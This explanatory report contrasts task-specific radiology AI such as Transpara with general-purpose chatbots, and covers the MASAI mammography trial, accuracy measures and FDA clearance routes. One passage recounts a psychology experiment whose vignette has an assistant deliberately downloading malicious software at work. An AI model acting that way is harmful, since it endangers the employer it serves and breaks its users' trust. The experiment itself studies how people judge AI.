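# Radiology AI and general-purpose language models: how public claims treat two technologies as one

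## Two technologies that share the name AI

Radiology diagnoses disease from images of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and ultrasound. It uses more artificial intelligence than any other field of medicine. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, and about three-quarters of them were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Many of these products do one narrow job, such as scoring mammograms for signs of cancer. Most people, though, know AI through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer almost any request in writing. The two kinds of software have a common ancestry, but they differ in what they learn from, what they produce and how people can check them. In public arguments about medical AI, people often apply evidence about one to the other without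 saying so.

### How a task-specific imaging model works

A task-specific imaging model is software that developers train on labelled scans to produce one defined output. A good example is Transpara, a product for mammography (breast X-rays) from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical that has a long published record.

Developing a radiology AI system starts with scans whose findings are already known. Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* that screening programmes have many of these, because they examine healthy women at regular intervals and keep the radiologist's assessment each time. An early version of Transpara used about 180,000 normal and 9,000 abnormal mammograms, according to Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020) in *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial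 intelligence*. Version 1.7.0 used more than one million, according to *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*. Few other areas of radiology have so many labelled scans. In *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation*, Flanders, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe labelling by hand as slow and laborious, and expertly labelled collections as rare.

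Developers next train a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. They feed in a mammogram and the network returns a number. If the number is low and the woman had cancer, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly so that the same image would now produce a higher one. After many passes over many thousands of images, the network can separate most cancers from most normal tissue, without anyone having written a rule for what a tumour looks like. Transpara uses convolutional networks, in which small filters slide across the image and respond to local patterns such as specks and edges. Developers then test the trained network on cases they held back. A harder test, external validation, uses patients and hospitals that played no part in development.

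The trained software turns each new examination into a score. In the version that Lång and colleagues tested, one set of classifiers and networks picks out suspicious spots, either calcifications (tiny calcium deposits) or soft-tissue masses. Another set grades each spot, and the software combines the grades into a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination. ScreenPoint set the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations fall at each level, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. A 10 therefore ranks an examination among the most suspicious tenth, but it is not a diagnosis. Version 1.7.0 worked from the images alone, without the woman's age, risk factors or earlier scans.

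A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold for acting on it. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, reviewed 24,427 screening mammograms at Johns Hopkins, where Transpara gave each one a raw score from 1 to 98. The vendor's cut-offs put scores up to 42 in a low-risk group, 43 to 74 in an intermediate group and 75 or more in an elevated group. Among the 19,287 women with no breast surgery or biopsy clips, counting only elevated scores as alarms caught 49.4% of the cancers and raised a false alarm for 2.7% of the women without cancer. Counting intermediate scores as well, with no change to the network, caught 92.1% of the cancers and raised a false alarm for 35.6% of the women without cancer.

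Finally, the software marks calcifications on the image with a diamond and soft-tissue findings with a circle, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back. Other imaging tools send an alert that moves an urgent scan up the queue.

The software's output can be wrong or inconsistent. Alström and colleagues X-rayed an artificial breast containing a lesion five times at ordinary clinical settings, changing nothing between exposures, and the lesion's score ranged from 33 to 56 out of 100. But the software performed the same task and returned the same kind of output each time, so five exposures were enough to reveal the variation.

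### How a general-purpose model takes in a scan

A general-purpose model starts from language. Developers train it on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, gives the standard formula, in which the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each token given all those before it. For a text of three tokens, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, that comes to:

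$$P(w_1,w_2,w_3)=P(w_1)\times P(w_2\mid w_1)\times P(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)$$

To generate text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Developers usually train the model further, which makes it conversational and less likely to produce harmful replies.

Images enter the same sequence. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this process in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, and its separate vision network converts each patch into a list of numbers. Averaging neighbouring lists reduces them to 256 "visual tokens", each representing a square 56 pixels wide. These are then converted into the numerical format that the language model uses for words and placed in the prompt beside the user's question.

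Early versions of this procedure discarded so much detail that a small calcification might disappear before the image reached the language model. This is less of a concern now. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and its model GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 30,000 of them per image. A mammogram of 3,328 by 4,096 pixels, a common size, needs 13,312 patches, so it would fit without shrinking.

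The two technologies still differ in their output. Older vision models, as Vo notes, produce labels or boxes around objects. A general-purpose model produces the next token, whatever the request, so its reply to a chest X-ray may be a list of possible diagnoses, a description of the ribs or a refusal, depending on what the user typed. It has no built-in output reserved for the probability of cancer. If the user asks for a percentage, the model generates the digits as it would any other text, and researchers have to test separately whether those digits match how often it is right (its calibration). There is also no threshold for a hospital to set. Anyone who wants to measure such a model's performance on scans must first fix the wording of the prompt and a rule for turning the reply into a yes or a no, and the result applies only to that prompt and rule.

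The flexibility of general-purpose language models is also their appeal. A mammography model has no output for a broken rib, and users can't ask it follow-up questions. But OpenAI warns in its developer guide that its model is unsuitable for interpreting specialised medical images like CT scans.

### Four things people call "AI in radiology"

Between and beside these two technologies lie others, and news reports tend to use one word for all of them.

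| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific imaging model | One type of scan | A score, mark or alert for defined findings | Transpara |
| Imaging foundation model | Very many scans, often with their reports | A base that developers adapt to many radiology tasks | Merlin |
| General-purpose model given a scan | Any image, with a question | Open-ended text | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini |
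| Language model for report text | What the radiologist wrote | Summaries, plain-language versions, labels | A chatbot that rewrites a report for a patient |

*Foundation models for radiology* (de Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to train an imaging foundation model. Developers can remove patches from a scan and have the model predict the missing parts, or have it predict the report that a radiologist wrote. The model then needs far fewer labelled examples for each task. Merlin, trained on more than six million abdominal CT images with their reports, can sort scans by 30 different findings with no retraining for any of them, according to *State of the art review of AI in renal imaging*. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of real findings it caught with the share of its reported findings that were right, was about 0.74 out of 1.

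*Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* lists four uses of "foundation model" in radiology, from a network that only encodes images to a system that handles images and text of every kind. It argues for keeping the four separate because they need different kinds of validation. Some of these models write reports and answer questions, so they belong partly to both technologies described above.

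General-purpose models process scans mostly because people upload them. HotHardware's *Claude AI Reviewed An MRI And Challenged A Doctor's Diagnosis* describes how Antoine Finkelstein, a software developer with a painful shoulder, gave his MRI to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to compare the tool's findings with the radiologist's.

Software that handles only report text is the easiest to mistake for software that reads scans. *Large Language Models in Cancer Imaging* describes how language models can standardise reports or put them into words that patients understand. A model doing this never processes the scan, so if the radiologist missed a tumour, the summary will leave it out too. A clinic could truthfully say that it uses AI "for your scan results", and many patients would think the AI was checking the images.

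Readers also can't tell from a company's name which technology a claim is about. Google makes both Gemini and a mammography system that British researchers have tested on National Health Service data.

### How to measure a test

Three measures recur in claims that AI detects disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test catches. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, so a specificity of 98.5% means a false alarm for 1.5% of healthy people. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real, the figure that matters most to a woman called back after screening.

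Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5% for the AI-supported arm of a large Swedish trial. These figures describe radiologists working with Transpara, not the software alone. If 1,000 women attend screening and 6 of them have breast cancer, screening at those rates finds about 5 of the 6 cancers (6 × 0.805 = 4.8). It also gives a false alarm to 1.5% of the 994 women without cancer, or about 15. About 5 of the 20 alarms, or one in four, are therefore real.

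*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers among the 1,110 women called back in the trial, or 30%, which is a little better than the calculation above. Prevalence explains the gap. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports 420 cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI-supported arm, which is close to 8 per 1,000. Using 8 instead of 6 in the same calculation gives 30%.

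Prevalence matters even more when researchers build a test set, or benchmark, with many diseased cases. If 500 of the 1,000 women had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield about 403 correct alarms and 7 or 8 false ones, so 98% of alarms would be correct. Plain accuracy misleads when disease is rare. A program that labeled every woman in the original example healthy would be 99.4% accurate but would miss every cancer.

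The area under the curve (AUC) describes a scoring system across all its possible thresholds. Each threshold gives a sensitivity and a false-positive rate, like the two pairs from Johns Hopkins. Plotting every pair draws a curve, and the AUC is the area beneath it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found an AUC of 0.928 for version 2.1 of the mammography software it evaluated on Norwegian screening data. This means that in a randomly chosen pair of one woman with cancer and one without, the woman with cancer has the higher score about 93 times in 100. An AUC requires a ranking, so a free-text reply has no AUC until researchers extract some kind of score from it.

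Figures from different studies are seldom directly comparable. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a sensitivity of 54.1% for Google's mammography system, against 43.7% for the first human reader. The Swedish figure of 80.5% is higher, but the British study followed women for 39 months, and a longer follow-up adds later cancers to those counted as missed. It also tested the software on its own.

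### What the two technologies have in common

There is a case for treating radiology AI and general-purpose language models as one technology. Both are neural networks whose weights come from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Their development also overlaps. *AI-Driven Digital Pathology* traces a path from early classifiers trained on labelled X-rays, through models that match images with the wording of reports, to models that write reports themselves. Gemma 3, a general-purpose language model, contains a vision network of about 417 million weights. Flanders and colleagues also describe how large language models can now extract labels from existing radiology reports at scale, which gives developers material for training imaging models. Success in mammography is therefore some evidence that networks can learn medically useful patterns from images, and a general-purpose model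 might learn them too.

Measured performance transfers much less well. In the Norwegian study, the newer version of the mammography software gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, and the older version to 87.1%. When researchers ran Google's system live at 12 British sites, the cases differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold had to be recalibrated. A figure that changes between versions of one product, or between hospitals using the same version, is not evidence for the performance of a different network that learned from different data to produce a different kind of output.

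### Conflation and its three forms

From here on, conflation means using evidence, approval or failures from one kind of AI to support a claim about another. The shared name "AI" makes this easy to do, even in good faith.

The most common reason to doubt an optimistic claim about medical AI is that its evidence may come from a different technology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, separates perceptual tasks, in which software flags findings in images, from open-ended reasoning about a patient. The strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, both perceptual tasks tested in randomised trials. A writer who cites those trials to recommend asking a chatbot about a lump is using evidence about one technology to support another. Replacing "AI" with the product's name usually reveals the problem, as in "Transpara helped Swedish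 radiologists find more cancers, so ask Claude about your MRI." It is fair to cite the same trials for the modest claim that machine learning can be useful in medicine.

Each of the FDA's 1,400 clearances covers a particular product for its intended use, the purpose that its maker states or implies, but a reader may take them as official confidence in AI at large. Even among products built on imaging foundation models, only one, Aidoc's CARE1, had clearance in 2025, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*.

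Chatbots' errors can discredit imaging tools. Milan Toma of the New York Institute of Technology and colleagues gave five general-purpose models the same CT image of a brain with an ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked blood vessel. MedBound Times' *AI Chatbots Not Built for Diagnosis, Study Warns* reports that one model called it a haemorrhage, or bleed, on the opposite side. The article's "20 percent" error rate is one wrong answer out of five about a single image, and it does not measure the accuracy of the software that flags strokes in hospitals. Toma himself distinguished the two, describing most successful medical AI tools as task-specific, but a patient who remembers only that "AI" confused a stroke with a bleed may not make that distinction.

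Psychologists have some evidence that people generalise in this way. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments, each with about 700 participants, who read about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work. In the first, participants thought worse of chatbots in general if the assistant was a chatbot, and worse of human assistants if it was human. In the second, the assistant had a name and participants judged all AIs or all humans. Their bad opinion spread to all AIs but not to all humans. Earlier work by Longoni and colleagues, on mistaken decisions in government welfare programmes, found that people generalised more from one AI's failure to other AIs than from one person's failure to other people. Neither set of experiments involved medical scans, and how much a chatbot's mistake lowers trust in a mammography tool is still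 unknown.

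## A mammography system tested in a randomised trial

Some of the strongest evidence that AI helps radiologists comes from breast screening in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues ran the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI, which is the standard in European programmes. In the other group, one or two radiologists read each examination with the AI system Transpara, version 1.7.0.

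### How the trial worked

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for screening every 18 to 24 months. At four sites the invitation also described the trial, and women could opt out at their visit. According to Hernström and colleagues, 172 of 106,106 did, so the remaining 105,934 were nearly the whole population the programme serves at those sites.

After each woman's X-ray, a random number generator in the hospital's image archive assigned the examination to the control group or the AI group. Neither the women nor the staff taking the images knew which group it was, but the radiologists did, because the software's output was on their screens. To stop radiologists from choosing the work they preferred, each rolled a die before a reading session and read control group examinations on a 1 to 3 or AI group examinations on a 4 to 6.

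In the AI group, Transpara scored examinations from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. In both groups, a radiologist who was unsure could refer a case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. The software failed to score 368 examinations, and two radiologists read those in the usual way.

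The radiologist could see the score from the start, both in the list of waiting cases and on the monitor. The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or above, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the images. Examinations in the top 1% of risk carried an extra flag, with an instruction to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that they showed the scores early because they expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer tumours when they knew it was likely.

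The interim analysis of the MASAI trial covered 39,996 women in the AI group. Radiologists found one cancer for every 14 examinations that the software scored 10, one for every 212 that it scored 8 or 9, and about one for every 5,000 that it scored 7 or less. But they called back only 416 of the 2,875 women with a score of 10, and 208 of those called back had cancer. Calling back every woman with a score of 10 would have included 2,667 with no cancer found at screening, instead of the 208 such women who were called back. The trial's low false-alarm rate therefore depended heavily on radiologists deciding not to call back most women with a score of 10.

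### What the trial found

The researchers published an interim safety check in 2023, results on cancer detection and workload for all participants in 2025, and results on interval cancers in January 2026. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after a screening that did not find it. The table combines the 2025 figures from Hernström and colleagues with the 2026 figures from Gommers and colleagues.

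| Outcome | With Transpara (53,043 women) | Two readers, no AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with almost the same number of false alarms. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, almost entirely because of the trial's design. Each of the 53,043 women needed one reading. The 3,800 who scored 10 and the 368 without a score needed a second, and each of the 2,023 consensus meetings took two more. That comes to 61,257, nine more than the trial counted. Lång and colleagues had estimated from the interim figures that the reduction equalled 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, although they did not time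 anyone. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, the same procedure would increase the number of readings.

Finding more cancers benefits women only if those cancers would otherwise have harmed them. Some tumours grow too slowly to do so, and detecting them, known as overdiagnosis, leads to needless treatment. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues stress that most of the increase was in small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that low-grade in situ cancers did not increase. Their data also give some reason for caution, because 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The AI group also had fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, although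 chance could explain a gap of that size.

### What a non-inferiority trial can establish

Interval cancers were the main outcome because they tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant, and MASAI was not designed to test whether AI reduces interval cancers.

Most trials test whether a new method is better than the old one. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new method could be worse by more than a margin that the researchers fix in advance. This makes sense when the new method has another advantage, which here was the saving in radiologists' work. The MASAI team set the margin at 20%, so they needed to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of standard reading. They found:

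$$\frac{1.55 \text{ per } 1{,}000}{1.76 \text{ per } 1{,}000} \approx 0.88 \qquad (95\%\ \text{confidence interval } 0.65 \text{ to } 1.18)$$

The confidence interval is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. Its upper end, 1.18, is below 1.2, so the trial narrowly met its goal. To establish a reduction, the whole interval would have to be below 1, but it runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The p-value was 0.41, which means that a gap at least this large would occur about 41% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

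The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 per 1,000 women, or about one fewer interval cancer for every 4,800 women screened. By a standard sample-size formula, a trial would need more than half a million women in each group to detect a difference that small reliably. The margin is also a matter of judgement, so someone who thinks saving radiologists' time doesn't justify an 18% rise in interval cancers could accept the trial's data but reject its conclusion.

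The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but some of it may reflect overdiagnosis. The trial counted interval cancers as missed, so sensitivity was 338 out of 420 (80.5%) in the AI group and 262 out of 355 (73.8%) in the control group. Most of the improvement came from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer, but the AI group had 65 more diagnoses. The difference could be due to chance, to overdiagnosis, or to tumours that were still undetected in the control group two years later, which would be a real gain. Later screening rounds can help to separate the last two explanations, because tumours missed in the control group should be found then.

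Some public accounts soon blurred the distinction between "no worse" and "better". ecancer carried The Lancet's press release, which said that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following" and did not mention statistical significance. ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT*, the manufacturer's account, has the 12% reduction in its headline and the more careful phrase "noninferior reduction" further down. An expert panel's paper from July 2026, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, describes the reduction as non-significant. The first two accounts concern the right technology, but anyone who relies on them to cite the trial as evidence for "AI" in general will be citing a stronger result than it produced.

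### What the trial did not test

Every mammogram in MASAI was read by at least one radiologist, so the trial does not directly support proposals such as a New York hospital chief's plan to read mammograms without radiologists. Gommers said in the press release that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

The best argument for letting software read some mammograms alone comes from the low scores. In the interim analysis, scores of 1 to 7 covered 30,464 examinations, about three-quarters of the total, and radiologists found only six cancers among them. A programme that left those examinations unread by radiologists would save a great deal of work and miss few of the cancers that screening now finds. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations with tomosynthesis,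 a three-dimensional form of mammography. The researchers estimated that sorting by AI score could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. But the study was retrospective, so they worked out from old records what would have happened, and nobody had to act on the software's result alone.

MASAI did not measure deaths, and its two-year follow-up was too short to do so. Finding more cancers does not guarantee fewer deaths. Lång and colleagues cite the example of tomosynthesis, which finds more cancers than ordinary mammography but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers.

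The trial's setting was also narrow. All the mammograms came from one model of X-ray machine, made by GE Healthcare, and one unit in Malmö read them for all four sites. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Swedish radiologists call back few women by international standards, about 2% in this trial, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. The gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. In extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hardest to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

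### Evidence from other programmes

Studies of other products and countries have mostly also found that software helps radiologists detect more cancers, although their designs are weaker. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled studies published up to the end of 2025. In five non-randomised studies, including an evaluation of 463,094 women in Germany's national programme, the detection rate was 22% higher with AI (confidence interval 8% to 37%). In three randomised or paired trials, including MASAI, it was 13% higher, with a confidence interval from 17% lower to 55% higher. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues warn that this pattern would be expected if confounding inflated the non-randomised results. Clinics and radiologists that adopt the software may differ from those that do not, and this may account for some of the extra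 cancers detected.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* followed women screened at NHS Grampian in Aberdeen, Scotland, in 2023. Among the 10,889 women in its evaluation, routine screening found 106 cancers and the AI helped to find 11 more. But there were problems before the software produced a score. An old coding error kept the images of 29.1% of women from reaching the software, and the software's exclusion criteria ruled out 10.4% of the examinations that did arrive. The trial's short name is GEMINI, but it is unrelated to Google's chatbot.

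England is now running a larger trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH). It launched on 23 November 2026 with £10 million and a plan to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups. In the first, two people read each mammogram; in the second, AI replaces the second reader; and in the third, AI assigns each examination to one reader or two, much as in MASAI. Each of about 30 centres will use one approved product, chosen at random, and at least one person will still look at every image.

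EDITH addresses several of MASAI's gaps. It tests for superiority in cancer detection, with the smallest worthwhile difference set at one extra cancer per 1,000 women, a figure its designers took from MASAI. It tests callbacks for non-inferiority, allowing at most two more per 1,000 women. Women whose mammograms the software cannot read stay in the AI groups for the analysis, so technical failures like those in Aberdeen will count against the AI. Towards the end, researchers will also compare the vendors' products on mammograms from the trial. The first results will come before interval cancers have had time to appear.

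### When the software moves to new hospitals

The reason to test several products at many sites is that imaging software often performs differently on data other than those its maker used to set it up. Ciurescu and colleagues cite a British screening programme that tried a commercial mammography system at the vendor's threshold. The system would have called back 48.3% of the women. For comparison, radiologists in Aberdeen called back a little over 4% in 2023. Recalibrating the threshold on local data lowered the system's rate to 13.0%. An upgrade to the mammography machines' software then roughly tripled the callback rate, although the AI had not changed.

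If a mammography machine renders tissue with slightly more contrast, the AI scores of healthy women can all rise, so that a threshold meant to flag the most suspicious few per cent flags far more. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* examined 498 machines, most of those in the UK screening programme, and found a range of image-processing versions, settings and dose levels. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swiss study that ran one commercial algorithm on 22,673 mammograms from three devices and found considerable variation in its performance.

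Even in MASAI, Transpara's scale did not fit the population exactly. It was meant to place a tenth of examinations at each score, but in the interim analysis 21% scored 1 and only 7.2% scored 10. The mismatch was harmless and reduced the number of double readings, but one in the other direction would have made the savings smaller.

Overall accuracy figures can hide these differences. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which AI software for prostate MRI had an AUC of 0.89 in one screening population and 0.84 in another. At a high-specificity threshold, the software more than doubled unnecessary biopsies in the population with the higher AUC, while finding about 26% more high-grade cancers. In the other, it cut unnecessary biopsies by more than 19% and found about as many serious cancers. A hospital could not have predicted either result from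 the AUCs alone.

### One product, one task, one workflow

Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) states in its headline that the trial "shows that AI improves breast cancer screening". The evidence supports a more specific claim. Transpara 1.7.0 assigned each mammogram to one or two experienced Swedish radiologists and marked suspicious spots for them. With this help, the radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no significant rise in false alarms, and interval cancers did not increase by more than the agreed margin.

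Other studies support a slightly broader claim, that mammography software can help radiologists find more cancers if each screening programme checks and recalibrates it locally. They do not justify assuming that every other product, or even a later version of Transpara, will perform as well. Lång and colleagues stored the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run updated software on them and compare the results with the women's outcomes. Researchers could use the same archive to test a general-purpose model. Until someone does, MASAI provides no estimate of how well ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would read a mammogram.

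## Why a cleared X-ray tool is a medical device and a chatbot usually is not

Few companies run anything like the Swedish trial before they sell radiology software. In the United States, most companies show the FDA that a new product resembles one already on the market and support the comparison with tests on stored scans. In September 2026, DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the American imaging company RadNet, got clearance this way for Chest XRay, software that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) lists the four kinds of finding it covers: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue that has filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the middle of the chest and the roots of the lungs, and abnormalities in the pleural space around the lungs, such as air that can make a lung collapse.

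DeepHealth built Chest XRay on a foundation model that it trained on a large volume of chest X-rays. The term "foundation model" also covers the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and anyone with a copy of their own X-ray can upload it to either chatbot. US law treats Chest XRay and the chatbots differently based on what each company says its product is for, not on how well the product reads X-rays.

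### What the maker intends

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA judges intent from evidence such as labels, advertisements, statements by company representatives, the product's design and the way the company distributes it. The same software can therefore be a device when one company sells it and not when another does.

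DeepHealth's intention is clear because it sells Chest XRay to help radiologists detect disease. An earlier product, ChestView US, shows how precisely a company has to define such a use. The FDA cleared it in February 2025 for the French company Gleamer. RadNet bought Gleamer in March 2026 for up to €230 million and said it would merge the company into DeepHealth, according to BioWorld. ChestView marks the same four kinds of finding as Chest XRay, so it is probably that product's forerunner, although Chest XRay's September clearance is separate and may rest on different data.

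The FDA's (2025) clearance documents for ChestView limit the software to adults who have symptoms such as a cough or chest pain, or whose doctors suspect one of the relevant findings. It is intended for radiologists and emergency physicians, who consult it while they read the X-ray themselves. If an examination falls outside these limits, the software returns the words "OUT OF SCOPE" and an explanation instead of a result. If it finds nothing, it prints the list of findings it covers, so that a doctor does not assume the X-ray is normal. Broken ribs are not on the list, so ChestView would not mark them.

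### Risk classes and predicates

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Bandages are in class I, most imaging software is in class II, and pacemakers are in class III. Devices in all three classes must meet general controls, which include registration with the FDA and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices usually also have to meet special controls, which the FDA writes for specific types of device.

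ChestView is a medical image analyzer, a class II device type. Carey notes in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the FDA used to put such software in class III. The special controls for this type include testing the software alone, testing doctors with and without it, and reporting the results in the labelling.

Companies can bring a medical device to market by three main routes. *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025) counts how many devices on the FDA's AI list had taken each route by July 2025.

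| Route | Which products | What the maker has to show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II products that resemble one already on sale | Substantial equivalence to that product | 1,195 |
| De Novo | New kinds of product with low or moderate risk | That controls can make the product reasonably safe and effective | 36 |
| Premarket approval | Class III products | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials | 16 |

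A 510(k) submission compares a new device with an existing product, called the predicate. The new device is substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use as the predicate and any differences in technology raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

A product without a suitable predicate has to take one of the slower routes. Clairity's Allix5, which the FDA authorised in May 2025, went through De Novo because it has an unusual purpose, which is to estimate a woman's future risk of breast cancer from an image rather than detect existing cancer. Later products can use a device authorised through De Novo as their predicate. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, from a consultancy that helps companies win clearance, found that ordinary 510(k) reviews took a median of 170.5 days in the second quarter of 2026. The two De Novo reviews that ended in that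 quarter took 328 and 485 days, which gives companies good reason to look for a predicate.

Gleamer's predicate for ChestView was Aorta-CAD, which also draws boxes on chest X-rays but looks for calcium in the aorta or a widened aorta. ChestView looks for neither. The FDA accepted the two as equivalent because both use deep learning to point out regions on an adult's chest X-ray while a doctor reads it. Gleamer never compared their accuracy on the same images, which would have made little sense because they look for different diseases. In a 510(k) decision, "equivalent" describes the kind of help a product gives and the kind of risk it carries.

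### The evidence behind one clearance

Gleamer therefore had to supply evidence about ChestView itself. It first ran the software alone on 3,884 chest X-ray examinations. Then it asked radiologists and emergency physicians to read 240 examinations twice, once with ChestView and once without it, at least a month apart so they would not remember the images. Panels of US radiologists had already decided which findings were present. The table gives the software's own AUC for each finding and how much the doctors' AUC rose with its help.

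| Finding | Software alone | Gain for emergency physicians | Gain for radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 0.930 | +0.136 | +0.038 |
| Middle of chest or lung roots | 0.922 | +0.158 | +0.057 |
| Consolidation | 0.952 | +0.099 | +0.059 |
| Pleural space | 0.973 | +0.127 | +0.034 |

All eight gains were statistically significant. Emergency physicians gained more than radiologists on every finding, probably because they have less training in reading X-rays and so more room to improve. A hospital considering ChestView should therefore look at the column for the doctors who will use it.

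ChestView has two thresholds, drawing a solid box for a high-confidence finding and a dotted box for a possible one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a nodule. At the rates in Gleamer's test, the software would draw a solid or dotted box for a nodule on about 41 of the 50, and on about 42 of the 950 patients without one, so about half of its alarms would be false. The solid boxes alone would give about 24 true alarms and 6 false ones, but they would miss more than half of the nodules. A doctor who learned to ignore dotted boxes would be using a much less sensitive product than the AUC of 0.93 suggests.

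This is more evidence than many buyers of medical software ever see, but it is weaker than a trial. Gleamer used existing X-rays, and no patient's care depended on what the readers decided. Doctors who know that the cases are part of a test may read more carefully than they would during a night shift. The study also could not show whether finding more nodules leads to earlier treatment or only to more follow-up scans. The Swedish mammography trial could address such questions because it followed women after screening.

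### What "FDA-cleared" tells a reader

Most clearances have even less public evidence behind them. In *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues reviewed 1,016 products on the FDA's AI list. Fewer than one in five cited prospective validation, in which researchers set up a test before collecting the patients' data. For 15.6%, the public documents gave no detail about the AI. Loganathan and colleagues also cite research that found up to a third of predicates did not use AI.

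These figures describe only published summaries, and Carey reports that the FDA left most of what companies had submitted out of its public list. If a summary doesn't mention a prospective study, that is therefore a strong hint, but not proof, that the company didn't do one. Buyers have to rely on what they can read, so a study that only the FDA has seen is of limited use to them.

The word "approved" overstates a 510(k) decision. The FDA's letter to Gleamer refers to a regulation on "misbranding by reference to premarket notification", which bars a company from suggesting that clearance amounts to official approval of its device. Loganathan and colleagues make this mistake in their title, which calls all 1,016 devices "approved" although 96.5% of them went through 510(k).

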